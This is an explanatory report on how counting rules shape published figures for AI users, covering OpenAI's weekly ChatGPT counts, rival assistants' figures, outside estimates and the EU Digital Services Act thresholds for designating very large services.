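# How Definitions Shape Counts of AI Users, Deployments, Incidents and Capable Models, and How They Mislead Policymakers

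## What a count depends on

Much of what governments know about artificial intelligence (AI) comes from counts. Companies publish how many people use their chatbots each week. Statistical offices estimate the share of firms that have adopted AI, and several databases log incidents in which an AI system did harm. Other counts cover the AI systems that organisations have deployed, the models powerful enough to fall under a law, and the test questions that a model got right. Ministers, legislators and regulators cite these figures when they decide what to regulate or fund.

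Every such figure depends on a definition of what is being counted, such as a user or an incident, and careful people choose different definitions. The problem is far older than AI. Statisticians face it when they measure migration and public debt, and social media companies face it when they measure their audiences. The basic tools for handling it are easiest to learn from those cases.

### Five choices

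The unit of count is the thing that adds one to a total. *Unit 1*, a lesson from a course on the SDMX standard for exchanging statistical data, includes two migration figures that look alike but have different units. The unit is a person in the number of foreign citizens living in Sweden, but an event in the number of migrations in Greece, so somebody who moves twice adds two to the Greek figure. Converting one kind of figure into the other requires knowing how often people move. Similarly, the number of accounts on an online service can differ from the number of people who use it. According to Meta's *Annual Report 2023*, some Facebook accounts are second accounts, and others are personal profiles created for a business or a pet.

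A count also depends on its population, the full set of units it is supposed to cover. The UN Statistics Division's *Glossary* (2023) distinguishes this target from coverage, the units that the data actually reach. Undercoverage refers to units the data miss, and overcoverage to units they wrongly include. Overcoverage can be large enough to show up in comparisons with outside data. For example, Meta concedes that its estimates of how many people use its apps sometimes exceed other organisations' estimates of how many people online could use them.

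A threshold for inclusion sets how much a unit must do to be counted. Link (2020), in *What Are Monthly Active Users?*, describes monthly active users as unique visitors who perform an action in an app within 30 days, a description that leaves the action unspecified. Link found companies' methods complicated at best and in some cases "utterly baffling". Meta counts anyone who visits while logged in, so someone who glances at Facebook for a second counts as much as someone who spends the evening there. A stricter test, such as posting a message, would produce a smaller number from the same records.

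The reference period is the time in which something must happen to be counted. Some counts refer to a single moment, such as the number of people living in Canada at the end of 2022. Counts of activity cover a day, a week or a month, and the length of the period greatly affects the count. OpenAI, for instance, reports ChatGPT's users by the week.

The last choice is how to handle duplicates. In its people count, Meta treats several accounts across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp as one person when its models attribute them to the same owner. The models use signals such as devices, internet addresses and user names, and Meta calibrates them against user surveys. The company puts the usual error at about 3 percent and warns that the true error could be larger. Its older Facebook count included duplicates, which Meta estimated in late 2023 at about 10 percent of monthly users, or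 some 300 million accounts.

Together these choices gave Meta four different audience figures for December 2023:

| What Meta counted | Average day in December | 30 days to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook users | 2.11 billion | 3.07 billion |
| People on any of the four apps | 3.19 billion | 3.98 billion |

The largest of the four counts is 89 percent higher than the smallest. Each follows its stated definition, and a journalist could defend more than one of them as the number of people who use Meta's products.

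### One log, three counts

An invented example shows how the reference period alone affects a count. Suppose 100 people use a product, 20 of them every day, 30 once a week and 50 once a month, with use spread evenly over the calendar. A person who uses it once every *k* days has a *d*/*k* chance of appearing in a window of *d* days, and is certain to appear if the window is at least *k* days long. The expected count is the sum of each group's size multiplied by its chance.

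| Group | Average day | Average week | 30-day month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 daily users | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 once-a-week users | 4.3 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 once-a-month users | 1.7 | 11.7 | 50 |
| Total | 26 | 62 | 100 |

So the same log yields about 26 daily, 62 weekly or 100 monthly users, and all three counts are correct. The other choices also change the total. If the threshold were two days of use in the month, the monthly count would fall from 100 to 50. If each of the 20 daily users kept a second account and used it every day, a count of accounts would reach 120. Adding up the 30 daily counts gives about 779, which is a fair measure of activity but greatly overstates how many people took part. The 20 daily users account for 77 percent of that activity.

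The gap between daily and weekly counts can be wider in real data. Reddit's *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives 116 million daily and 444 million weekly unique visitors for the same quarter, a ratio of 3.8, compared with 2.4 in the invented log. Multiplying the daily figure by seven and dividing by the weekly figure suggests that the average weekly visitor came on fewer than two days out of seven, which a reader could not work out from the weekly figure alone.

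### Totals and rates

All the figures so far are totals. A rate divides a total by something else, such as accidents per thousand people, so it also depends on how the denominator is defined. A total and its rate can move in opposite directions. If a town's accidents rise from 100 to 150 while its population doubles, the total rises by half but the rate falls by a quarter. A hospital planning its beds needs the total, while a resident wondering whether the town has become more dangerous needs the rate, and might reasonably prefer accidents per mile driven to accidents per person. When the denominator measures the activity in which the harm could have happened, as miles driven does, statisticians call it the exposure.

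Changing a ratio's denominator can matter more than changing its numerator. Meta's average revenue per person for the last quarter of 2023 was $10.10 when the company divided its total revenue by the number of monthly users of its apps. Meta later switched to daily users and recalculated earlier quarters, and its *Earnings Presentation Q4 2025* gives $12.33 for the same quarter. The new figure is about a fifth higher, even though it excludes revenue from virtual-reality hardware and related products, because fewer people use the apps on a given day than in a given month.

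### How a correct figure misleads

Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees the use of official figures, has spent several years working out when an accurate statement is misleading. OSR's *A new definition* defines a misleading statement as a descriptive one that "the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support", even though it is otherwise accurate. OSR earlier considered judging speakers by their intentions but rejected that as difficult and subjective. It now asks what a reasonable person would take a claim to mean. Applied to counts, this test identifies errors of level, trend and comparison.

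A wrong level makes people believe that something is larger or smaller than it is. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, claimed to have cleared the backlog of asylum decisions by the end of 2023. On 31 December, 98,345 applications were still awaiting an initial decision. His claim held for an older "legacy" group of cases, if some sort of initial review counted as clearing a case. Most listeners would have understood "cleared" to mean that nobody was waiting. A reader of the invented log would make the same error by assuming that all 100 monthly users rely on the product, when only 20 use it daily.

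A change in definition or method can create a false trend. A company that reported 26 daily users one year and 62 weekly users the next could show growth of 138 percent even if nobody's habits had changed. A subtler case occurred in the third quarter of 2022, when Meta recalibrated its models against new survey data, which added about 30 million people to its daily count. The reported total rose by roughly 50 million that quarter, so more than half of the apparent growth probably came from the recalibration. Meta disclosed this in a note under the chart. When such a change makes later figures incomparable with earlier ones, statisticians call it a break in series.

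The choice of period can also hide a real change. If all 50 once-a-month users in the log became once-a-week users, the weekly count would rise from 62 to 100 and the monthly count would not change. Sunak's 2023 statement that "debt is falling" similarly depended on dates and definitions. A revision to gross domestic product had lowered the debt ratio in the most recent months, but OSR judged that an ordinary listener would have heard a broader claim about debt or government policy, which the figures did not support.

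A false comparison sets side by side two figures that follow different rules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Scottish Government compared a prevalence estimate from its own epidemic modelling with one from the Office for National Statistics' infection survey. OSR's *Misleadingness* concluded that the sources did not allow "a quantified and uncaveated comparison". Similarly, a product with 100 monthly users looks bigger than one with 70 weekly users, but if people use both as in the invented log, the second has about 114 monthly users. Even one company's counts may not be comparable between countries. Meta believes duplicate accounts are markedly more common in places such as the Philippines and Vietnam than in more developed markets, so ranking countries by Facebook accounts would favor the former.

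A count that is always 10 percent too high gives the wrong level but the right growth rate. It may be adequate for an investor watching one company but useless to an official comparing two countries.

### Definitions for business, for statistics and for law

How an organization defines a count depends largely on why it is counting. The UN Statistics Division uses the term "commercial data" for data that companies and other non-government bodies collect in the course of their operations, for their own purposes. A company that sells advertising wants to know how many people it can show an advertisement to tomorrow, and the number of daily users is a good guide. It may also prefer whichever count makes it look largest. Either motive can lead the company to report the same number, which is one reason to examine the definition before the motive.

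In its guidance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acknowledges that measures such as daily and monthly active users vary significantly between companies (Federal Register, 2020). The SEC generally expects a company that includes such a measure in its management report to investors to define it clearly, explain how it is calculated, and say why it is useful and how managers use it. If the method changes, the company should consider disclosing the differences, the reasons and the effects, and whether to recalculate old figures. This is a decent standard, but it serves investors and leaves the choice of measure to the company. From 2024, for example, Meta stopped reporting three of its four audience figures and kept only daily active people.

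Official statistics start from a question about the country as a whole. An office that runs its own survey can choose a unit and population that fit the question and keep them the same over time. Such surveys are expensive and slow, they burden respondents, and the office can still choose a poor unit or population.

Definitions that trigger a legal duty also have to let people work out whether the duty applies to them. For value-added tax, businesses need to know whether they must register. The resulting register is what the UN Statistics Division calls administrative data, collected to run the tax. Where small traders fall below the registration limit, the register can include every business the tax authority needs and still undercount the country's businesses. Unlike most statistical definitions, legal ones also change behaviour, since a firm just under a limit has a reason to stay there.

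### An argument in four premises

The case that definitions of AI counts mislead policymakers can be put as a chain:

1. Counts of AI depend heavily on definitions.
2. Many of those definitions serve commercial ends, or their authors do not disclose them.
3. Policymakers read the counts as measuring something else.
4. Their decisions are worse as a result.

The first premise is logically trivial, and the invented log already shows it. The more interesting claim is that two defensible definitions, applied to the same reality, can give answers far enough apart to change a conclusion. For example, rewording a Census Bureau question raised the measured share of US firms using AI from 10 to 17 percent. Evidence against the claim would be counts that move in step under different definitions, since a reader could then convert between them. Meta's figures fall between these two cases. Its four counts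 all grew during 2023, but by 3, 6, 6 and 8 percent.

Testing the second premise requires checking whether each published figure comes with its unit, population, threshold, period and rule on duplicates. A few bad examples would not justify the word "many". The two halves of the premise also need to be tested separately, because a commercial definition stated in full may do little harm, while an undisclosed one is a problem whoever wrote it. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, Goldschlag raises the further concern that company data may not last, because businesses have different incentives from governments and can stop publishing a series that is no longer profitable.

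The third premise is about how readers interpret figures, so evidence about the figures alone cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a speech, an impact assessment or a law in which somebody gives a count a meaning that its definition does not support. For example, an official misreads a weekly user figure by presenting it as the number of citizens who depend on the product, not by simply quoting it. Misreading can also begin with data on the wrong unit, such as workers rather than firms. Goldschlag points out that surveys of workers are poorly suited to finding out why firms hire or lay people off, however well the survey office runs them.

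The last premise is the hardest to prove. Goldschlag's warning that without better measurement policymakers "risk getting the policy response wrong" is plausible, but it is about risk. Showing actual damage requires identifying a particular decision, tracing how the count affected it, and giving good grounds for thinking that a different count would have led to a better decision. The effect is easiest to trace in laws with numerical thresholds, because the count itself determines who owes a duty. In most other decisions, officials weigh a count alongside lobbying, budgets and their prior convictions, so they may have made the same decision even if the number was badly wrong.

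## What counts as a user of an AI product

When OpenAI reports how many people use its chatbot, ChatGPT, it is counting accounts and web browsers. This rule appears in a footnote to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by company researchers and academic economists. The study traces the product's growth from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when it had more than 700 million weekly active users.

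Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* sets out the footnote's method. OpenAI counts people who log in by their credentials and people who don't by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Someone with a work account and a private account therefore counts twice. So does someone who visits logged out on both a phone and a laptop, or who deletes the cookies and comes back. The study acknowledges that the total can exceed the number of individuals.

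### How far duplicates can move the total

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in a given week, each with an account. Fifteen of them also use a second account, and ten also visit once without logging in. The company would then count 100 + 15 + 10 = 125 users, 25 percent too many. If those ten cleared their cookies midweek and visited again without logging in, the count would reach 135.

Applying the first version of the example to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI now reports would leave 960 million people. Applying Meta's estimate that about 10 percent of Facebook's monthly users were duplicates would leave 1.08 billion. Both figures are illustrations, because no reliable public estimate of ChatGPT's duplicate rate exists.

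Changing the counting rule can also distort growth. If the company in the example had first counted only accounts, it would have reported 115 users. Adding logged-out visitors a year later would show growth of about 9 percent, even if no one new had used the product. According to Radar Digital, it is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out visitors in its public figures, or whether it still uses the method from 2025. The ChatGPT user figures may therefore contain a change in method that outsiders cannot date.

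Some errors make the count too low. A family that shares one account counts as one user. The 700 million figure covered only consumer plans, according to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for*, so it left out employees who used ChatGPT only through an employer's business subscription.

### The 1.2 billion

OpenAI announced its latest user figure at its developer conference on 29 September 2026. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) promises developers access to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". The Japanese version, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), gives a total of 1.2 billion users and omits "weekly". Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users". That sentence, quoted by CTV News, gives no reference period.

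| Date | OpenAI's count | Period stated |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 400 million | Week |
| July 2025 | 700 million | Week |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Week |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Week |
| 31 July 2026 | More than 1 billion | None |
| 29 September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Week in English, none in Japanese |

The July figure is hard to fit into this series because OpenAI later dated ChatGPT's first billion-user week to August, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. If both statements are right, the July count probably covered a longer period or included other products, since it referred to "our models" rather than ChatGPT.

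The last increase is also surprisingly large. ChatGPT took more than five months to go from 900 million weekly users to a billion, and then OpenAI reported another 200 million within two months. Students returning to school and new features could explain part of that. But "collective" might also mean that OpenAI had started adding up users of several products. The wording fits either explanation, and policymakers need to know which is right to judge how fast use is growing.

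On 4 December 2026, people on social media rediscovered the footnote and began to question the 1.2 billion figure. Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately manipulated it. The footnote had been public for more than a year, which is evidence against concealment, although few people who read a conference announcement will look for a working paper.

### From accounts to people

The practice of counting accounts as people starts with OpenAI and its co-authors. When the weekly count passed 400 million in February 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote that the company was serving "5 percent of the world every week", according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users*. That figure is 400 million divided by the world's population, which treats every account as a person. Chatterji and colleagues wrote in their abstract that around 10 percent of the world's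 adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

The second claim is more cautious than it looks, and its 10 percent holds up reasonably well as a rough figure for adults. There were roughly 5.8 billion adults worldwide in 2025, so 700 million would be about 12 percent of them. For 10 percent to be exactly right, duplicates and users under 18 would have to make up about a sixth of the count, which is plausible. The count also excludes people who use ChatGPT less than once a week, many of whom would say they had adopted it.

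Others repeated the figure without its caveats. Harvard (2025), where one of the economists works, reported that about 10 percent of the global adult population "is using the technology". *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University, a research and teaching body within the UN system, lists more than 700 million weekly active users alongside the statement that "roughly 10% of the world's adults use ChatGPT weekly".

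Of the sources here, UNU's summary comes closest to an official document that treats the count as a number of people. It is weak evidence that the count misleads policymakers, because UNU was summarising research and took the percentage from the researchers, and no government based a decision on it. The same conversion would matter more with the newer figure. 1.2 billion is about 20 percent of the world's adults, while the 960 million from the worked example is about 16 percent. A minister could say "one in five adults" or "one in six" depending on the duplicate rate, which OpenAI has not published.

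### Why OpenAI reports weeks

Most large consumer products report monthly users, but OpenAI reports weekly users for ChatGPT. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect*, a commentary on the economics of apps, identifies only one other product of that size with a weekly figure, Apple's App Store, and Apple publishes it irregularly. Reporting weekly users seems modest, since the weekly count is normally lower than the monthly one.

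Mobile Dev Memo nevertheless describes several advantages for OpenAI in reporting weekly rather than monthly users. One is that outsiders can't easily compare ChatGPT with Facebook or Instagram. Another is that revenue per user looks higher. When ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users, its revenue was running at about $20 billion a year, or $22 per weekly user. If twice as many people used it in a month, revenue per monthly user would be only $11, and investors would compare that with other consumer companies' figures.

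The weekly count also leaves more apparent room to grow. If an app can reach at most 4 billion people, a company that reports 1 billion users can promise to quadruple that number, but one that reports 2 billion can only promise to double it. A count over a shorter window also responds more to a well-timed release. Suppose a chatbot has 100 weekly and 200 monthly users, and a new model brings back 20 people who had not visited for over a month. The weekly count rises by 20 percent and the monthly count by 10 percent. If those 20 people had last visited two weeks before, the weekly count would still rise by 20 percent, but the monthly count would not change.

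All of this depends on ChatGPT having far more monthly than weekly users, which Mobile Dev Memo infers from a belief that many people try the product and then stop using it. But Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated about 1.1 billion monthly users in May 2026, according to The News in Data. OpenAI's weekly count was then between 900 million and 1 billion, so the monthly figure was at most about 1.2 times the weekly one, well short of double. The comparison is rough, because duplicates could inflate OpenAI's figure and Sensor Tower may miss some use. Still, it is evidence against there being a large group of occasional users whom the weekly figure leaves out.

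The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reported that OpenAI had an internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. OpenAI has also cited the 1.2 billion figure to advertisers, but it is a poor guide to how many people they can reach. In October 2026 the company sold advertising in 89 countries and showed it only to people on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI has about 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), so the advertising-free plans can account for at most about 8 percent of users. The limit on countries may exclude more. Duplicates also matter to advertisers, who could pay to reach the same person twice.

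A count of accounts can still be adequate for managers who follow a single product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* samples one in a thousand users who opened their accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, these users sent 50 percent more messages a day than at the start, and they had tried twice as many distinct tasks. Second accounts hardly affect this comparison if the share of users who have them stays about the same. The analysis needs a consistent rule for accounts that become inactive, because dropping them would raise the average even if nobody's habits changed.

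OpenAI also publishes data for policymakers, where it is more careful about what it counts. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) counts messages on consumer plans, warns that leaving out business and education products understates use at work, and gives no total number of users. It ranks countries by messages per capita. Japan rose from 43rd to 35th in one quarter, but an official who wants to know how widely AI has spread can't tell from the ranking whether more people in Japan had started using ChatGPT or existing users were sending more messages.

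### Opening an assistant and being shown one

People mostly have to seek out ChatGPT, while several of its rivals are built into products they already use for other purposes. Meta AI appears in WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google's Gemini comes with Android phones. By their companies' own counts, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months and Gemini in about 41, while ChatGPT took about 44 months to reach a billion weekly users. Which of the three reached a billion users fastest depends on whether tapping a button in WhatsApp counts as using an AI product.

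Google and Microsoft have each reported both kinds of user, and the counts differ widely. On its earnings call in July 2025, Google reported more than 450 million monthly users for the Gemini app and more than 2 billion for AI Overviews, the summaries shown above search results. Someone who looks up a train time and glances at a summary counts in the second group without having asked for AI. On its call that month, Microsoft reported more than 100 million monthly users of its Copilot apps and more than 800 million of AI features across all its products. The broader count was roughly four times the narrower one for Google and roughly eight times for Microsoft.

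| Product | Latest count given here | Period | Main question about the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | Week | How many accounts and cookies are duplicates? |
| Gemini | 1 billion, about August 2026 | Month | Does use through other Google products count? |
| AI Overviews | Over 2 billion, July 2025 | Month | Did the person read or want the summary? |
| Meta AI | 1 billion, May 2025 | Month | What must someone do inside WhatsApp or Instagram? |
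| Copilot apps | Over 100 million, July 2025 | Month | Which apps belong to the family? |
| Grok | 117 million, March 2026 | Month | How does use inside the social network X count? |
| Claude | No company total | None | None to examine |

Both kinds of count are valid, but they suit different purposes. A health ministry worried about false medical advice would want to include people who only saw a search summary, since they could act on it. A ministry studying whether people have come to rely on AI would want to count those who chose to open an assistant, preferably those who did so often. Adding the two counts together, or citing the larger one as proof of demand, is misleading.

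Counts of registered accounts can include people who signed up and never returned. They also don't fall when people lose interest, unless the company deletes accounts. The News in Data notes that some early figures for Facebook and Instagram were registrations or loosely described "active users", which makes a chart comparing ChatGPT with early Facebook less exact than it looks.

### Outside estimates

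Independent firms offer a partial check on companies' own figures. They generally observe a sample of devices or web traffic and scale it up to the population. Their advantage is that they apply one method to every product. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026. Google announced 900 million that month, 36 percent more. Google's figure may include people who reach Gemini through other Google products, whom a panel of app users could miss.

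The only available user counts for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are outside estimates, and they differ widely. ChannelNews' *ChatGPT hits 1 billion users in record time* cites Sensor Tower for 56 million monthly app users in the second quarter of 2026. The News in Data cites the same firm for about 245 million in May, more than four times as many. The two figures most likely differ in scope. Shah (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes fastest app in history to reach 1 billion monthly users*, specifies that Sensor Tower's app count excludes the web, and Claude's users may do much of their work in a browser. A third estimate, from the web analytics firm Similarweb, gives Claude's mobile app 157 million monthly users in August. That could reflect very rapid growth since the spring or a different method, and we can't tell which from the figures alone.

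Figures from a single forecaster can mislead when a report omits the period they cover. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 30 percent of US internet users will use ChatGPT weekly in 2026, 21.8 percent will use Gemini and 5.4 percent will use Claude. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* attributes figures of 36.6, 27.4 and 5.4 percent to Emarketer without giving a period. The first two look like monthly figures. If they are, Claude's 5.4 percent is probably still weekly, and the comparison understates Claude's use relative to the other two.

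After Anthropic mocked ChatGPT in adverts, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that ChatGPT had as many users in Texas as Claude had in the whole United States, according to The Decoder's *Altman claims ChatGPT has more users in Texas alone than Claude*. About 9 percent of Americans live in Texas. If Texans use ChatGPT at the same rate as other Americans, Emarketer's weekly forecast implies that ChatGPT's Texan users equal about 2.7 percent of US internet users, half of Claude's 5.4 percent. But Claude was growing so fast that Altman may have been right when he made the claim.

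Population surveys avoid duplicates because each respondent is one person, but the wording of the question determines who counts as a user. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34 percent of US adults had ever used ChatGPT. That figure includes people who tried it once, so it can't be compared with a weekly count. Surveys also often miss embedded AI, since respondents may not know that a search summary or a suggested reply came from a language model. Still, a well-worded survey is a better source than any company total for how many residents deliberately use these tools and how often, which seems to be what most policymakers want to know.

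### Disclosure to investors

Securities law puts the strongest pressure on American companies to explain their counts. In its 2020 guidance, the SEC asks a company that includes a user figure in its management report to define the figure and explain how it is calculated. The company is also asked to disclose any underlying estimates or assumptions if the figure would be materially misleading without them. By that standard, a weekly user count based partly on cookies would need a plain statement about duplicates, similar to the one Meta gives for Facebook.

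The guidance has so far done little for AI products. It covers management reports, not product launches or conference posts, and OpenAI does not expect to list its shares until 2027. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing measures the business by spending, with 11,900 customers above $100,000. SpaceX's filing does give a user count, the 117 million monthly users of Grok. But The News in Data found no explanation in the filing of how the company treats people who encounter Grok inside X, which is the kind of choice that can multiply a total.

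Going public may lead OpenAI to improve its definition of a user or to stop publishing its user count. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". The company still plans to increase the number. Twitter, now X, is an example of what can happen when a headline count loses its commercial value. Its monthly users peaked at about 336 million in early 2018, and it then replaced the figure with a narrower count of daily users to whom it could show advertising. People studying the platform's reach could no longer update the monthly series.

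## When a user count triggers legal duties

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires providers of platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly active recipients in the EU every six months. OpenAI must publish this figure, though it can choose whether to announce a weekly user figure. Once a service reaches 45 million monthly recipients, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate it as "very large".

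Designation brings the Act's heaviest duties. OpenAI must now assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, undergo independent audits every year and give regulators data on request, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to Search Engine Journal, fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A company's count of its own users therefore helps determine how closely regulators supervise it.

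### Who is an active recipient

The Act defines active recipients separately for platforms and search engines, and the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) reproduces both definitions. An active recipient of a platform is anyone who asks it to host something or sees something it hosts. An active recipient of a search engine must have "submitted a query" and "been exposed to information indexed and presented on its online interface". This includes people who search without logging in, but excludes those who open a search page and leave without typing anything.

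Recital 77, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, covers duplicates and automated traffic. It says a person who uses both a website and an app should count once "where possible" (Prighter, *Recital 77*). But the Act doesn't require providers to track individuals, and the Commission's guidance says it doesn't permit them to do so for this purpose. Some duplicates among logged-out visitors are therefore likely to remain.

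Lewis Silkin's *Deadline day is tomorrow for the DSA user reporting requirement* explains that providers may leave out bots and scrapers if they can do so without further tracking or processing of personal data, but they don't have to. Suppose two services each reach 42 million people and 4 million bots. One filters out the bots and reports 42 million, while the other reports 46 million and crosses the threshold.

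The published figure is an average of monthly counts over six months. The guidance, which does not bind the Commission, also describes the figure more loosely, as reflecting everyone who engaged with the service at least once in the previous six months. If a service has 40 million users each month and a quarter of them are new each month after the first, its monthly average is 40 million, but the looser description, read literally, would give 90 million. The Act specifies an average, so the average is the better reading.

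### How ChatGPT crossed the threshold

OpenAI's figures cover ChatGPT search, the feature that looks things up on the web.

| Six months ending | Average monthly recipients in the EU | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

The counting method could easily have changed the result only in the first of these periods, when a count 9 percent higher would have reached 45 million. Averaging probably affected the result too. Search Engine Land reported that the previous six-month figure was 11.2 million, so the average had risen by about 5 million a month. If growth was linear, ChatGPT search had about 54 million recipients in March 2025 alone. Averaging stops one busy month from changing a service's legal status, but it also means a fast-growing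 service reaches the threshold later.

OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*, and the Commission said it was assessing it. The assessment took ten months. By then the debate was over whether a generative AI assistant could be a search engine at all, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the number was no longer the difficulty. OpenAI reported the rise to about 159 million in late April 2026, while the Commission was still deciding, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until about the end of the year to comply.

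The European Commission shows 159.1 million beside ChatGPT in its list of designated services, but it has not endorsed the way OpenAI produced the number. In a note, it explains that the figures come from providers and are "without prejudice to the assessment by the Commission of the methodology". OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the help page with the newest figure, gives no method and warns against using the average for any other purpose. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI handles duplicates here as it does in its weekly count of accounts and cookies.

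### Counting the search feature, regulating the chatbot

Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a letter, and gets an answer without a web search, is a ChatGPT user but not a recipient of ChatGPT search. Officials have not always distinguished between the two. In April 2026 a Commission spokesman said OpenAI had published "user numbers for ChatGPT", according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI described the same figure as covering ChatGPT search. The Commission's list also names the whole product beside the count for one feature.

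Officials gave this count a wider meaning than its definition supports, but this had no effect on the threshold test. If more than 45 million people use ChatGPT's search feature, then more than 45 million people use ChatGPT. The confusion would matter to an official who wanted to know how many Europeans use ChatGPT, because the search figure leaves out those who don't use search.

How many it leaves out is hard to say. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46 percent of queries. The share of people who trigger at least one search in a month, and so count as recipients, is probably much higher. If every query had an independent 46 percent chance of triggering a search, a person who sent five queries in a month would have a 95 percent chance of being a recipient. The true share would be lower than this calculation suggests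 because users vary, and some only ever ask for help with code or letters.

The Commission dealt with the mismatch by treating ChatGPT as a single "hybrid service". Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to prompts and queries "including by searching the web". On this reading, the search feature brings the whole product into the category, and the search count is enough to show that the product is large. The decision may explain how far the duties extend to conversations that involve no search, but the Commission had not published it as of 6 November 2026.

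Lorente and Gardhouse, of the think tank The Future Society, go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training data, because the model stores and retrieves knowledge in a way comparable to an index. They also think that custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users can build, give ChatGPT some features of a platform. If the first argument were right, nearly everyone who types a prompt would count as an active recipient. That reading of the counting rule seems strained, since the definition refers to information "indexed and presented", and a model's parameters hold no list of pages. Their case for assessing the risks of the whole product is stronger and doesn't depend on the user count.

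The Commission has designated at least one other service based on the use of a single feature. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026), the Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million monthly users of Channels, the app's public broadcasting feature.

### Zalando and the people who might have seen something

The case of the fashion retailer Zalando shows that counting users of a whole site or only part of it can decide whether a company is designated. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers, and only hosting those sellers makes it an online platform under the Act. The Commission designated it in April 2023 based on a count of more than 83 million users. Zalando put the relevant number at about 30 million, derived from the value of other sellers' sales.

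The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando showed the same page for some products whoever the seller was, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as size. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it.

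The sales-based figure was a poor substitute because people can see a listing without buying anything. But the court only presumed that users were exposed, so the true number could be well below 83 million. Zalando now publishes monthly averages of 74.5 million users for its retail business, far above the threshold, and 26.8 million for third-party content, far below it.

In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, legal scholar Garot explains what the judgment means for other providers. Providers can't exclude people from their counts for not having registered, bought anything or accepted cookies. They can exclude accidental visits that involved no real exposure, and the court noted that the minimum length of a visit can range from 3 to 45 seconds depending on the service, which leaves plenty of room for choice. Garot also reports the court's view that overestimates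 pose no problem for designation, which depends on a threshold, whereas underestimates would defeat the Act's purpose.

That view is right for a service well above the threshold, but it is less convincing for the service with 42 million people and 4 million bots, which would take on duties that lawmakers meant for larger services if its bots were counted.

Zalando had complained from the start that the Commission based its designation on visitor numbers but based other companies' designations on user numbers, Pinsent Masons reported in 2023. Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. One of its six grounds of appeal is that the lower court wrongly presumed exposure, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in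 EU Official Journal* (2026).

### The fee cases

Very large services also pay for their own supervision, roughly in proportion to their active recipients. For the 2023 fees, the Commission estimated recipients by applying one method to data from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, the firms whose estimates of Claude's audience varied widely. It set aside the companies' own figures because their methods differed and some companies claimed confidentiality. Meta and TikTok both sued the Commission over the fees.

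In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (10 September 2025), the General Court of the European Union accepted the use of a common method for counting recipients. A fee depends on each service's size relative to the others, so consistency matters more than the exact level. Suppose two services with 100 million and 50 million recipients split a €3 million bill, paying €2 million and €1 million. If both counts are 20 percent too high, the payments stay the same, but if only the larger service's count is too high, its share rises to about €2.12 million. A threshold works differently, because an error shared by every service can still put one of them above it.

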